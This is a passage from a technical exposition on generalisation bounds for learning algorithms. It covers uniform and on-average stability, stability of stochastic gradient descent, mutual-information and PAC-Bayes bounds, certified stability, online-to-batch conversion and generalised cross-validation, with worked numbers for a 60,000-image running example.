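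The case against uniform bounds for deep networks is therefore also incomplete. The two-sphere experiment shows that a two-sided bound can fail for a real network on one task, but it doesn't rule out a one-sided bound for networks with low training error. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest trying other tools, including algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained predictor changes when one training example changes.

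## Bounding the training procedure by its sensitivity to single examples

A lookup table memorises its training images, so if we replace one, the table's answer on the old image changes from right to wrong. A training procedure is algorithmically stable if changing any one example hardly changes its result. Such a procedure cannot memorise in this way, and its stability bounds the generalisation gap without reference to a hypothesis class.

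### Swapping a training example for a fresh one

Let A(S) be the predictor that a training procedure A returns on the training set S. The procedure is ε-uniformly stable if, for every pair of training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, the losses of A(S) and A(S′) differ by at most ε on every example z. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced this definition in 2002. When training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) compares losses averaged over those choices.

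A short argument shows that ε bounds the expected gap.

1. Draw a training set S and a fresh example z′. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with its i-th example zᵢ replaced by z′.
2. The expected training error is the expected loss of A(S) on zᵢ, averaged over i. Because zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from the same source, exchanging them changes no expected value. So the expected training error is also the expected loss of A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on z′, averaged over i.
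3. The expected test error is the expected loss of A(S) on z′. Subtracting gives

expected gap = average over i of E[ loss(A(S), z′) − loss(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′) ]

Each pair of losses is measured on the same example z′, and the two training sets differ in one example, so the losses differ by at most ε. The argument doesn't depend on the number of weights, and it takes the worst case over training sets and test examples instead of a supremum over the hypothesis class.

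The right-hand side of the equation is the on-average stability of the procedure. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) also proves that it equals the expected gap exactly, so a bound through on-average stability need not be loose. For the lookup table, the first loss is 1 and the second is 0, which gives the correct gap of 100%. But calculating on-average stability requires averaging over the unknown source.

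Uniform stability is of little use for the 0–1 loss. If training involves no randomness, replacing an example changes the loss on z by either 0 or 1, so ε is 0 or 1. The results below therefore concern the smooth losses used to train networks.

### Minimising with a penalty on the weights

Suppose the loss is convex in the weights w and its slope is at most L. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖². Let w be the minimiser on S and w′ the minimiser on S⁽ⁱ⁾.

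1. The two objectives differ in one of n terms, and w′ is the best choice for the second objective. Moving from w to w′ therefore raises the first objective by at most 2L‖w − w′‖/n.
2. The penalty makes the first objective curve upwards, so the same move raises it by at least (λ/2)‖w − w′‖².
3. Together these give ‖w − w′‖ ≤ 4L/(λn). The loss on any example changes by at most L times this distance, so

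ε ≤ 4L²/(λn)

A larger λ makes training more stable, but it also pulls the weights away from those that fit best. If all allowed weight vectors have length at most 1, the penalty can raise the training loss by up to λ/2. The expected test loss exceeds the lowest test loss in the class by at most the stability bound plus λ/2. The table gives the values for L = 1 and 60,000 examples.

| λ | Bound on the gap | Largest rise in training loss | Sum |
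|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.0005 | 0.067 |
| 0.0115 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.05 | 0.051 |

The best λ and the smallest sum both shrink like 1/√n.

### Stochastic gradient descent and training time

Hardt and colleagues bound the stability of stochastic gradient descent without assuming that it reaches a minimum. They compare two runs, on S and on S′, that start from the same weights and visit training set positions in the same order. They assume that the loss is convex, that its slope is at most L, and that the slope changes at a rate of at most s.

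At most steps, both runs use the same example. If the step size is at most 2/s, a gradient step on a convex loss never moves two weight vectors further apart, so the distance between the runs doesn't grow. With probability 1/n, the step uses the position where the sets differ. Each run then moves by at most the step size α times L, so the distance grows by at most 2αL. Adding up the steps and multiplying by L gives

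ε ≤ (2L²/n) × sum of the step sizes

With L = 1, a step size of 0.01 and 60,000 examples, one pass over the data takes 60,000 steps, and the step sizes add up to 600. The bound is 0.02 after one pass and 0.2 after ten. With a constant step size, n cancels and the bound grows by 2αL² per pass, so doubling the data does not tighten it unless the step size or the number of passes also decreases.

The optimisation error falls as training continues, so it has to be balanced against the stability bound. Averaging the weights over the run halves the stability bound. Nemirovski and Yudin showed that the optimisation error of the averaged weights after T steps is at most D²/(2αT) + αL²/2, where D is the distance from the starting weights to a minimiser. With D = 1 and the same settings, the two bounds add up to 0.016 after one pass and 0.105 after ten. With the best step size for each length of run,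 the sum is 0.0071 for one pass (α = 0.0024) and 0.0059 for ten (α = 0.0003). More passes therefore lower the sum slightly, provided the steps are much smaller.

If the loss is also strongly convex, which a penalty on the weights ensures, each step brings the weights of the two runs closer together. The bound is then 2L²/(λn) however long training lasts.

Chen and colleagues show that, for smooth convex losses, the worst-case stability and optimisation error of any iterative method must add up to at least a constant times 1/√n. So if a method has stability s(T)/n, where s(T) grows with the number of steps T, and its optimisation error does not depend on n, that error cannot fall faster than 1/s(T). Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent converges faster than plain gradient descent, so it must be less stable.

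### A guarantee for one training set

These bounds limit the gap averaged over all training sets, but the owner has only one. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 60,000 examples, the original argument of Bousquet and Elisseeff gives a gap of at most about 600ε + 0.5% at 95% confidence. The factor 600 grows like √n. Feldman and Vondrák reduced it to logarithms of n in 2019, and a year later Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy reduced it to a single factor log n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed that factor too. Up to a constant, their bound is

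gap ≤ ε·ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

At a fixed confidence level, no bound that uses only ε and n can have a better order, but the constants still matter. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen bound the p-th moment of the gap with explicit constants, and applying Markov's inequality with p = 3 gives a bound on the gap of about 269ε + 2.7%. One pass with a step size of 0.01 has ε = 0.02, so this bound is over 500%, although the average gap is at most 2%. Getting the bound down to 10% would require a step size of about 0.00014.

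The term √(ln(1/δ)/n) remains even for a procedure that ignores its data and has ε = 0, because it comes from estimating the error of a fixed predictor. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, showed that a small training error shrinks it, just as in the bounds for finite classes. For any η > 0 and a loss of at most M,

R ≤ (1 + η)·R̂ + c(1 + 1/η)·(ε·ln n + M/n)·ln(1/δ)

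At zero training error, the noise term is of order 1/n instead of 1/√n, or about 0.002% instead of 0.4% for 60,000 examples. These percentages leave out the constant c, which is unspecified, so the formula doesn't give an actual percentage for the bound. A low training error and a low ε are also hard to achieve together. For example, reducing the penalty on the weights in ridge regression improves the fit to the data but makes the result less stable.

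Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy also answered a question from 2009 about strongly convex losses. They proved that, with high probability, exact minimisation of the training loss comes within about L²·ln n/(λn) of the lowest possible loss in the class. Earlier stability arguments had left a term of order 1/√n.

On-average stability can benefit from a small training error more directly. The bound for stochastic gradient descent assumes that the loss on the differing example always has the maximum slope L. But a smooth, non-negative loss has a slope of at most √(4s·loss), and each run trains on its own version of the differing example. Once a run fits that example to a loss of 0.0001, the slope is at most 0.02 when s = 1, so later steps on it barely separate the runs. Richards and Kuzborskij's *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) applies on-average stability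 to overparameterised networks with few layers. Its bound depends on how far gradient descent must move from its starting weights to reach the nearest network that fits the data. The paper also shows that, with noisy labels, stopping early lets the error approach the best possible as the data grow.

### Learning without uniform convergence

In two-label classification, a class is learnable from every source exactly when a uniform bound holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues constructed a learning problem outside classification where this equivalence fails and learnability depends on stability instead.

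The learner has to guess the centre h of a cloud of points, and each example is a point with about half of its coordinates hidden at random. The loss is the distance between h and the point, measured on the visible coordinates. Suppose every point lies at zero, so the best guess is zero. With ten examples and 2,000 coordinates, there is an 86% chance that at least one coordinate is hidden in all ten. A guess of 1 on that coordinate and 0 on the others has zero training loss, but its expected loss is ½ because a new example reveals the coordinate half of the time.

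With infinitely many coordinates, some coordinate is hidden in every example, however many the learner collects, so the largest gap in the class never falls below ½. Empirical risk minimisation can also fail. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a tiny term to the loss so that only one guess minimises the training loss. That guess has an expected loss of at least ½, compared with at most 0.01 for the best guess.

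The loss is convex with a slope of at most about 1, so the argument for penalised minimisation applies. With 60,000 examples, adding the penalty (λ/2)‖h‖² with a suitable λ brings the expected loss within about 0.012 of the best, whatever the number of coordinates.

The bad guess still has a gap of ½ under the penalised loss, so the usual explanation of a penalty, that it restricts the learner to a smaller class with a smaller uniform bound, fails here. A fixed limit on the length of h doesn't help either, because the limit has to shrink to zero if every point lies at zero but has to be 1 if every point lies at distance 1.

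Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then prove that, for bounded losses, a problem is learnable if and only if some stable procedure approaches the lowest possible training loss as the data grow. Part of the proof converts any successful learner into a stable one by running it on only √n of the n examples. Replacing an unused example doesn't affect the result, so if losses lie between −1 and 1, replacing one example changes the loss by at most 2/√n, averaged over positions. For 60,000 images, this means training on only 245, so the construction proves that a stable learner exists but is impractical for training a network.

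Nearest-neighbour classifiers can produce any pattern of labels, so uniform bounds can't explain why they work. In 1978, Rogers and Wagner bounded the error of these classifiers by measuring how sensitive they are to single examples.

### Information about the training set in the weights

Another measure of sensitivity is the mutual information I between the trained weights and the training set, the number of nats that one reveals about the other. It is zero if training ignores the data. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, describe it as capturing how sensitive the trained model is to its data. Russo and Zou, and then Xu and Raginsky, proved that

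expected gap ≤ √(2σ²I/n)

if the loss of each fixed predictor has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For losses between 0 and 1, σ is at most ½ and the bound is √(I/2n).

This is the finite-class bound with I in place of ln|H| and without the confidence term. Since I is at most ln|H|, it is never looser than the finite-class bound. It is closely related to the PAC-Bayes bound, because I is the average KL term under the best possible prior. For 60,000 images, the bound is at most 10% only if I is at most 1,200 nats. A network that fits 60,000 random labels must contain at least 138,000 nats of information about them, which gives a bound of at least 107%.

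Unlike a uniform bound, this bound depends on both the training procedure and the source of the data. But one run isn't enough to calculate the mutual information I, because I depends on the weights that training would return on other training sets. The mutual information can also be infinite, as it is when training returns the exact average of n numbers drawn from a normal distribution, even though that average gives only about 1/(2n) nats of information about any one of the numbers.

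Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues classify the refinements that address this problem. Some measure the information that the weights contain about single examples or subsets of the data. Steinke and Zakynthinou draw two candidates for each place in the training set and toss a coin to choose between them. They measure how much information the weights reveal about the tosses, which is at most ln 2 nats per example.

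For gradient descent, the refined versions can fail where uniform stability succeeds, and Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give a counterexample on which most of them fail. A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose every example z is a vector of length 1 along one of so many axes that no two examples share an axis. The loss is −w·z, and gradient descent starts from zero, with step sizes that add up to √n. It returns a vector of length 1, equal to √n times the average training example. With n = 60,000, the loss of this vector is −0.004 on every training example and 0 on a fresh one.

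The gap is therefore 0.004. Replacing an example changes the loss on any input by at most 0.004, so the stability bound equals the gap. But the weights determine which candidate from every pair was in the training set, so the information reaches its maximum of ln 2 per example. The Steinke–Zakynthinou bound is then √(2 ln 2), or 118% of the range of the loss, for any n. Mutual information depends on whether an example can be detected from the weights, however little it changes the loss.

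### Why the bounds fail for neural networks

A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so a gradient step can push two runs apart even when both use the same example. With step size α and smoothness constant s, each step can multiply the distance between their weights by up to 1 + αs. If α = 0.01 and s = 1, the factor after one pass over 60,000 images, one per step, can reach about e^600, or 10^260.

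Hardt and colleagues keep the bound finite by assuming that the step size at step t is at most c/t for some constant c. The two runs are identical until they first reach the differing example, which usually takes thousands of steps, and by then the steps are too small to separate them much. For a loss between 0 and 1, with q = s·c, they obtain

ε ≤ (1 + 1/q)/(n − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(q+1)) · T^(q/(q+1))

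The table uses L = 1, c = 1 and 60,000 examples.

| s | One pass | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 43% | 350% |
| 100 | 91% | 891% |

The bound is small only when the loss curves gently. It also assumes step sizes much smaller than those used in practice, below 0.00002 after the first pass. Some common techniques improve the constants. Weight decay at rate μ replaces s with s − μ, gradient clipping limits L, and dropout reduces the effective L.

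Better constants would solve only part of the problem, because ε covers every possible training set. The small Inception network in the random-label experiment had a gap of 90% on random labels but only 14% on the true labels. The random-label gap means that the uniform stability of its training procedure, measured by the error rate, cannot be below about 90%. A stability bound has to depend on the data to distinguish the two cases. Kuzborskij and Lampert partly addressed this in 2018 by averaging over training sets from the actual source, but the owner does not know that source.

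### Certifying stability for one data set

In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (October 2026), Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker used formal verification, which proves properties of a program for all inputs in a given range, to calculate stability for the data set at hand. Their four-step method does not assume that the loss is convex or smooth.

1. Fix the random choices of training. For a number k, follow the run with an interval for every weight in place of a single value. At each step, the interval must contain every value that the weight could have if someone had replaced up to k training examples with arbitrary others.
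2. Pass a held-out example through the network with these intervals as weights. The result is a lower and an upper limit on its loss, and the width between them limits how much the replacements can change the loss.
3. Average the widths over the held-out examples, add a margin for sampling error, and repeat for several values of k, including k = n.
4. Multiply the result for k + 1 replacements by e^(−k/√n), take the largest of these products, and multiply it by a correction factor. At 95% confidence the factor is 3.9, whatever the size of the training set.

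The last step is necessary because the gap is an average over training sets, and training may be stable on the observed set but unstable on others. Replacing one example changes the largest discounted value by a factor of at most e^(1/√n), so its value on the observed set is probably close to its typical value. The discount also limits the influence of data sets that differ from the observed one in many examples. With 500 examples, the value on a set that differs in 22 of them is reduced to 37% of its size.

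The resulting bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than those from Hardt and colleagues' formulas. Numerical estimates can come closer to the true gap, but they are not guaranteed to stay above it, and one based on Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound repeatedly fell below it.

The networks are tiny by current standards. Most have one hidden layer of 16 units and train on 500 examples with two labels. The tasks include separating odd from even MNIST digits, with each image reduced to 50 numbers, and separating animals from other objects in ImageNet pictures. For the ImageNet task, the small network takes fixed features from a pretrained ResNet-18 as input. For recognising hate speech, it takes them from language models with one or two billion weights. As with the 80-bit judges, the bound covers only the small trained part. Calculating a bound from 100 values of k took 2.0 to 3.5 seconds for 100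 training steps.

The intervals are wider than the true range of each weight, and this excess accumulates over training steps and layers, so the bounds loosen and can become vacuous. Larger batches and stronger gradient clipping tighten the bounds.

The method also needs a lot of data. The image experiments use 1,000 held-out examples, twice as many as the training set. Even if every width were zero, the sampling margin for 100 values of k would make the final bound at least 7% of the loss's possible range. Testing the network directly on the same 1,000 labelled examples would bound its error rate to within 3.9 percentage points of the measured value. The main certificate also bounds only the average gap over training sets. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker give a version for the observed training set, but for 500 examples it multiplies the width for k = n by about 56.

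### Networks that fit their data exactly

Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, asks when stability can explain why a predictor with zero training error works on new data. Katende tracks the distance between the predictions of two training runs whose training sets differ in one example. At step t, training multiplies this distance by at most aₜ and adds at most bₜ. Combining these bounds over all the steps gives a certificate, which is an upper bound on the final distance. If the certificate is small, so is the expected gap between training and test error.

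Katende also argues that the certificate is not always small for predictors that do well. In some linear regression problems with benign overfitting, the excess risk is close to zero, but the certificate stays above a fixed constant with at least a fixed probability. In these problems, replacing one training example can change the predictor substantially in directions that new inputs rarely contain.

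This is weaker evidence against stability than it seems, because an exact fit to noisy labels has a large gap between training and test error. In the regression with 60,000 examples and a noise variance of 0.5, the training error was 0 and the test error was 0.50, so any valid bound on the gap must be at least 0.5. A stability bound of that size would be tight.

Uniform stability fails more clearly on Nagarajan and Kolter's noise-memorising classifier, because the classifier's generalisation gap is only 0.004%. The classifier mislabels any training example if the example's noise is negated, but a classifier trained without that example labels the negated version correctly, so the uniform stability is 100%. The failure comes from the worst-case test input. On-average stability avoids it by using only fresh examples from the source, and by the identity at the start of this section it equals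 the gap, 0.004%.

Katende's experiments use linear regression on synthetic data, with 256 examples and 512 weights. Raising the step size of gradient descent from 0.05 to 0.4 increased the certificate eightfold, from 0.0056 to 0.045, but the test error rose only from 0.06044 to 0.06045. Shuffling the labels did not noticeably change either one. Both were much larger with the Adam optimiser than with gradient descent, but Katende had not tuned Adam's step size. The certificate therefore measures how far the two runs diverge, but in these experiments it gave little information about the test error.

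## Estimating the test error from records of the training run

Stability bounds have to account for training sets other than the one used. The actual training run leaves a record, such as the loss on each example, the gradients and the path of the weights. If training uses each example only once, the recorded losses are enough to bound the test error, and the bound has no term for the size of the network.

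### Losses recorded before each update

Suppose the network trains on the 60,000 images in random order and sees each image once. Before each update, the owner records the current network's loss on the next image, which is 0 if the network classifies it correctly and 1 otherwise. Call this image zₜ and the network hₜ₋₁, since it has had t − 1 updates. The network hₜ₋₁ depends only on the starting weights and the earlier images, and zₜ is independent of both. Given the run so far, the expected recorded loss is therefore the test error R(hₜ₋₁).

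Let Dₜ be R(hₜ₋₁) minus the recorded loss. The Dₜ depend on each other, but each has mean zero whatever came before it. Such a sequence is called a martingale difference sequence, and Hoeffding's argument still works for it.

1. Given the past, Dₜ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. The expected value of e^(λDₜ), given the past, is therefore at most e^(λ²/8) for every λ.
2. Applying this to the last step, then the one before it, and so on, shows that the expected value of e^(λ(D₁ + … + Dₙ)) is at most e^(nλ²/8).
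3. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the sum reaches n·a is at most e^(nλ²/8 − λna). Choosing λ = 4a makes this e^(−2na²).

Setting the last expression equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average of R(h₀), …, R(hₙ₋₁) ≤ average recorded loss + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For 60,000 images the margin is 0.5%, the same as for a single predictor fixed in advance. The owner may change the learning rate midway in response to the record, because the proof assumes only that the next image is fresh. The method also works for batches if the owner records each batch's losses before updating the model on it.

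This method is called progressive validation, and using it to turn recorded losses into a guarantee is called online-to-batch conversion. *One-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparametrized Two-layer Neural Networks* (2021) credits the conversion to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2004) and notes that theorists must still prove that the recorded losses will be small. Someone who has already trained the network can read them from the record.

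### What breaks the argument

On a second pass, the network has already trained on the images, so the recorded losses are no longer a reliable estimate of the test error. For example, a lookup table that answers wrongly on every unseen image has a recorded loss of 100% on the first pass, which matches its test error, and 0% on the second. The guarantee can therefore use only first-pass losses, and it covers only the networks from that pass. Training on 60,000 images usually takes many passes, so the guarantee does not cover the final network.

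Duplicates cause a similar problem within a single pass. Suppose a tenth of the stream consists of copies of earlier examples that the network has memorised. If its error on new examples is 5%, the recorded loss averages 4.5%, and the 0.5-point shortfall uses up the whole margin. Repeats are harmless if the source itself produces them, because fresh examples then repeat earlier ones just as often.

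The guarantee also applies to the average test error of the successive networks, including the poor early ones. If the test error after t images falls in proportion to 1/√t, its average over the run is about twice its final value. Averaging over only the last 10,000 images removes most of this excess but raises the margin to 1.2%. The owner can get a guarantee for a single predictor by drawing one of the recorded networks at random for each new input. A vote among the networks has at most twice their average error. Certifying the last network alone requires an extra assumption, such as that its test error is no higher than the recent average.

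The same kind of record can compare two learning methods on one stream of data. *Rolling validation* keeps a running total for each method and needs only the newest example and the current predictor to update it. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) analyses rolling validation for linear regression and shows that the totals identify the better method, assuming that no single example influences the predictors too much.

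### Language-model pre-training

Engineers who pre-train a language model watch its loss on each new batch of text. If every document appears once and in random order, the curve of these losses is a first-pass record. The documents are the independent examples, because neighbouring tokens depend on each other. The usual loss has no upper limit, so it must be capped for the margin above to apply. With a million documents and a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the margin is 0.12%.

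Training runs do not always use each document exactly once. GPT-3's developers reported in 2020 that their run covered less than half of its main web crawl but repeated Wikipedia more than three times. Developers of the strongest current models rarely publish such figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of a loss curve comes from text the model had not seen before. Web collections also contain many copies of the same text. A developer can correct for much of this repetition by storing a fingerprint of each document and counting its loss only on first appearance, though this misses near-copies. The result bounds the loss on the pre-training mixture, not on the tasks for which others later fine-tune the model.

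### Correcting the final training error

For some linear models, a formula corrects the final training error even after training has made full use of every example. In ridge regression, each fitted value is a weighted sum of the training labels. Let Sᵢᵢ be the change in the fitted value for example i when that example's label increases by 1. The sum of the Sᵢᵢ is the effective number of fitted parameters, df. If there are fewer features than examples, df equals the number of features when there is no penalty on the weights, and a penalty lowers it.

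The error that the model would make on example i without having trained on it follows from a short argument.

1. Let f₋ᵢ be the predictor trained without example i. Add the example back, but with f₋ᵢ's own prediction as its label. The best fit stays the same, because f₋ᵢ fits the new point exactly and was already best for the others.
2. Change that label to the true one, yᵢ. The fitted value moves by Sᵢᵢ times the change, which is Sᵢᵢ·(yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)).
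3. The remaining training residual is therefore (1 − Sᵢᵢ)·(yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)).

Dividing each training residual by 1 − Sᵢᵢ thus gives the leave-one-out error without any retraining. Generalised cross-validation (GCV), which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978, replaces every Sᵢᵢ with the average, df/n:

estimated test error = R̂ / (1 − df/n)²

With a training error of 0.25 and df/n = 0.5, the estimate is 0.25/(1 − 0.5)² = 1.0. These values arise, for example, with 60,000 examples, 30,000 normally distributed features and a noise variance of 0.5. The fit absorbs half of the noise, which leaves a training error of 0.25. The test error is 1.0, with 0.5 from the noise in new labels and 0.5 from the errors in the weights.

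GCV estimates the test error but does not bound it. Under suitable assumptions the estimate approaches the test error as the dataset grows, but it can be too high or too low, and it comes with no failure probability δ. When the model fits the data exactly, the formula becomes 0/0. The estimate is then the limit as the penalty shrinks to zero, which can be positive and accurate.

### Tests on features from real networks

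Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested GCV on features from residual networks with 18 to 101 layers. The features of an image are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to all its weights, computed at fixed weights. Ridge regression on these features gives a model with as many parameters as the network. On CIFAR-10 the regression had an error rate of 6.7%, compared with 4.3% for fine-tuning the network itself. On Food-101, a collection of photographs of dishes, the error rates were 21.3% and 15.3%.

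The researchers varied the number of training examples and the strength of the penalty, then compared GCV with the squared error on test data. Over 90% of the estimates were within 0.09 of the true value, in both absolute and relative terms. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the true error. The weight-norm measure, which appears in norm-based bounds, is the length of the weight vector divided by √n.

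| Data and network | GCV | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18, untrained | 0.996 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.999 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, pretrained | 0.996 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.999 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, ResNet-101, pretrained | 0.979 | −0.483 |

Models with larger weight norms tended to have lower errors in every case, which is the opposite of the expected relationship. Wei and colleagues also prove that GCV's error is roughly of order 1/(λ√n), where λ is the strength of the penalty, if the features obey a law from random matrix theory. Nobody can check this condition directly, because it depends on the unknown data distribution, but the measurable consequences they tested agreed with it. The estimate applies to the regression model on fixed features, not to the fine-tuned network.

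### Estimates at every step of the run

GCV can also be computed at every step of gradient descent on the squared error, because the fitted values are weighted sums of the labels. But Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, prove that it is inconsistent at almost every stopping time, even when the features are independent normal variables and the true function is linear. In a simulation with 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, its estimate strayed far from the true error. Step 1 of the argument above fails because adding example i back with the label f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) changes the run, since earlier predictors in the run predicted other values at xᵢ.

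True leave-one-out errors remain accurate along the whole training path, even when the true function is not linear. In the limit, stopping where the leave-one-out error is lowest does as well as stopping at the best step. Computing these errors directly takes one training run per example. Patil and colleagues give a method that needs less computation, but only for least squares.

*Gradient descent inference in empirical risk minimization* (2024) avoids the extra runs by calculating, at each step, a correction for the dependence between the weights and the training data. *Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (Han and Imaizumi, 2025) extends the idea to networks with several layers. Its method adds a few closed-form calculations to each step and estimates the test error whether or not training has converged. It assumes that the input values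 are independent of each other, that the label depends on a single weighted sum of them plus noise, and that the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of examples. The theory does not cover the running example, because neighbouring pixels in an image of a digit are strongly correlated and no single weighted sum of the pixels identifies the digit.

Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, follow the leave-one-out gap itself. For each example they take the loss of the network trained without it minus the loss of the network trained with it, and average over the examples. This average Δ starts at zero and changes at the rate

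dΔ/dt = −c(t)·Δ + ε(t)

The term ε(t) is the total variance of the examples' gradients divided by n − 1, and it drives the two runs apart. The factor c(t) measures how strongly the shared examples pull them together. If ε and c were constant, Δ would level off at ε/c. In an experiment on distinguishing two classes of MNIST digits, ε and c both shrank as training progressed.

This method can be far tighter than a general bound. Suppose the source produces only two examples, with orthogonal inputs and equal probability. Training and test error differ only if the training set misses one of them, so with n training examples the true gap is of order 2^−n. Weight-norm bounds shrink only as 1/√n and mutual-information bounds as 1/n. Yang and Chaudhari derive a formula for Δ from gradients along the training path and report that it closely matches the actual gap for several architectures and data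 sets. Using Δ to estimate the gap assumes that more data never raises the expected test loss, which is not true of every large model. Measuring c(t) also requires runs with examples left out. In their MNIST experiment, Yang and Chaudhari omitted 100 of the 50,000 images at a time and averaged over 100 runs.

### Guarantees built from the gradients

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, prove a generalisation bound that holds with high probability for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps. Each training example lowers the loss on any input z at a rate proportional to the dot product of the two loss gradients. Adding up these products over the run gives the *loss path kernel*, which measures how similar z is to that training example. The trained network's loss on z is its starting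 loss on z minus the average of this kernel over the training examples.

This makes the loss function linear in a suitable space, so the argument for linear classifiers applies. The squared norm is the drop in training loss over the run. The squared length of example i is the squared length of its gradient, accumulated over the run. If G is the average of these accumulated values, the main term is

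Γ = 2·√( (drop in training loss)·G / n )

With a drop of 0.9, G = 100 and 60,000 examples, Γ is 7.7%. The bound on the gap is the sum of Γ, a confidence term (3.4% here) and a remainder, which is needed because the kernel depends on the training set. The proof uses stability to show that other training sets would give a similar kernel.

The theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1 with limited slope and curvature, and a training time T fixed in advance. For networks, the remainder is of order e^(T/2)/n^(3/4) or √(T/n), whichever is smaller. It is negligible for short runs but reaches order 1 when T is comparable to n. For training in batches, the remainder grows as T/√n, where T counts the batches. On the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, it exceeds 100% after 224 batches, ignoring constants and logarithms.

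In their experiments, Chen, Wang and colleagues calculated Γ but not the remainder. Γ followed the gap closely for a two-layer network trained on 4,000 pictures of cats and dogs, and it rose as they replaced more labels with random ones. On the same task, the norm-based bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky was 12,557. Γ also followed the gap of a ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10. These results support Γ as an indicator of overfitting, but Γ alone is not a guaranteed bound on the gap.

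### Guarantees built from the curvature

The PAC-Bayes theorem needs a random predictor, and ordinary training already contains some randomness in its starting weights. Clerico, Farghly and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes*, take the distribution of the starting weights as the prior and the distribution that training turns it into as the posterior. Their bound covers the one network that the run returned, with high probability over the data and the starting weights. For losses between 0 and 1, the description length in the kl bound becomes

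ln( ρ₀(h₀) / ρ₀(h_T) ) + total curvature accumulated along the path

Here ρ₀ is the density of the starting distribution, and h₀ and h_T are the first and last weights. Curvature matters because gradient descent brings nearby starting points closer together in directions where the loss curves upwards. The more the distribution of possible networks contracts around the returned one, the more the data have determined which network is returned.

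Suppose the training error is zero and training does not change the length of the weight vector. The first term is then zero if all the starting weights come from the same normal distribution. If training shrinks the cloud by a factor of 1,000 in 1,000 of the 100,000 directions and leaves the others alone, the total is about 6,900 nats and the bound is 10.9%. If every direction shrinks by a factor of only 2.7, the total is about 100,000 nats and the bound is 81%.

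The owner must fix the training time beforehand, or choose from K listed times for an extra ln K nats. The bound grows without limit as training continues, because the cloud collapses onto the minima. The version for discrete gradient steps requires a step size of at most 1/(2M), where M is an upper bound on the curvature along the path. In practice, full-batch gradient descent often drives the largest curvature to about four times the value this condition allows. Clerico and colleagues report no experiments and leave the tightness of the bound to future work.

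Other work suggests that the result may be loose. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) derives an exact equation that splits each step's progress into a cost and a change in distance from a reference point. These terms distinguish optimisers that reach the same training loss, but their relation to the generalisation gap differs between networks. The equation also yields a PAC-Bayes certificate with a prior independent of the data, but for large networks this certificate is vacuous unless the curvature is nearly the same in all directions.

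Another group of bounds uses the fractal dimension of the path, a measure of how thoroughly the weights fill the space around them. *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity* (Sachs, van Erven and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier bounds of this type also contain a mutual-information term, which can be infinite. The paper removes this term by considering every network that training could return on mixtures of two samples. For 60,000 images there are 2^60,000 mixtures, so the owner cannot list these networks.

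### How training outputs move test outputs

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, May 2026) proposes a theory that tracks the network's outputs instead of its weights. Its record of the training run is the tangent kernel at every moment, which describes how adjusting the weights to change one training output changes the others. The kernel's effects, added up over the run, divide the training outputs into a *signal channel*, the directions in which training reduced the loss, and a *reservoir*, the directions in which it did not. Errors in the reservoir never moved the weights, so they cannot have affected any test prediction. By the same equations, a network that fits every label exactly has no error left in the reservoir, so this result alone cannot explain why fitting noisy labels does little harm.

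For the squared error, they prove that a fixed linear map takes the total movement of the training outputs to the total movement of the test outputs. The theorem makes no assumption about the data and holds even if the kernel changes a lot. In their experiment, the change in the kernel peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's initial size. The predicted test movement correlated with the true movement at 0.991 and had a relative error of 0.165. Calculating the map requires following the test inputs through the whole run. Anyone who has those inputs can run the trained network on them directly, and neither method gives the correct labels. The theorem describes how training shapes predictions but does not bound the test error.

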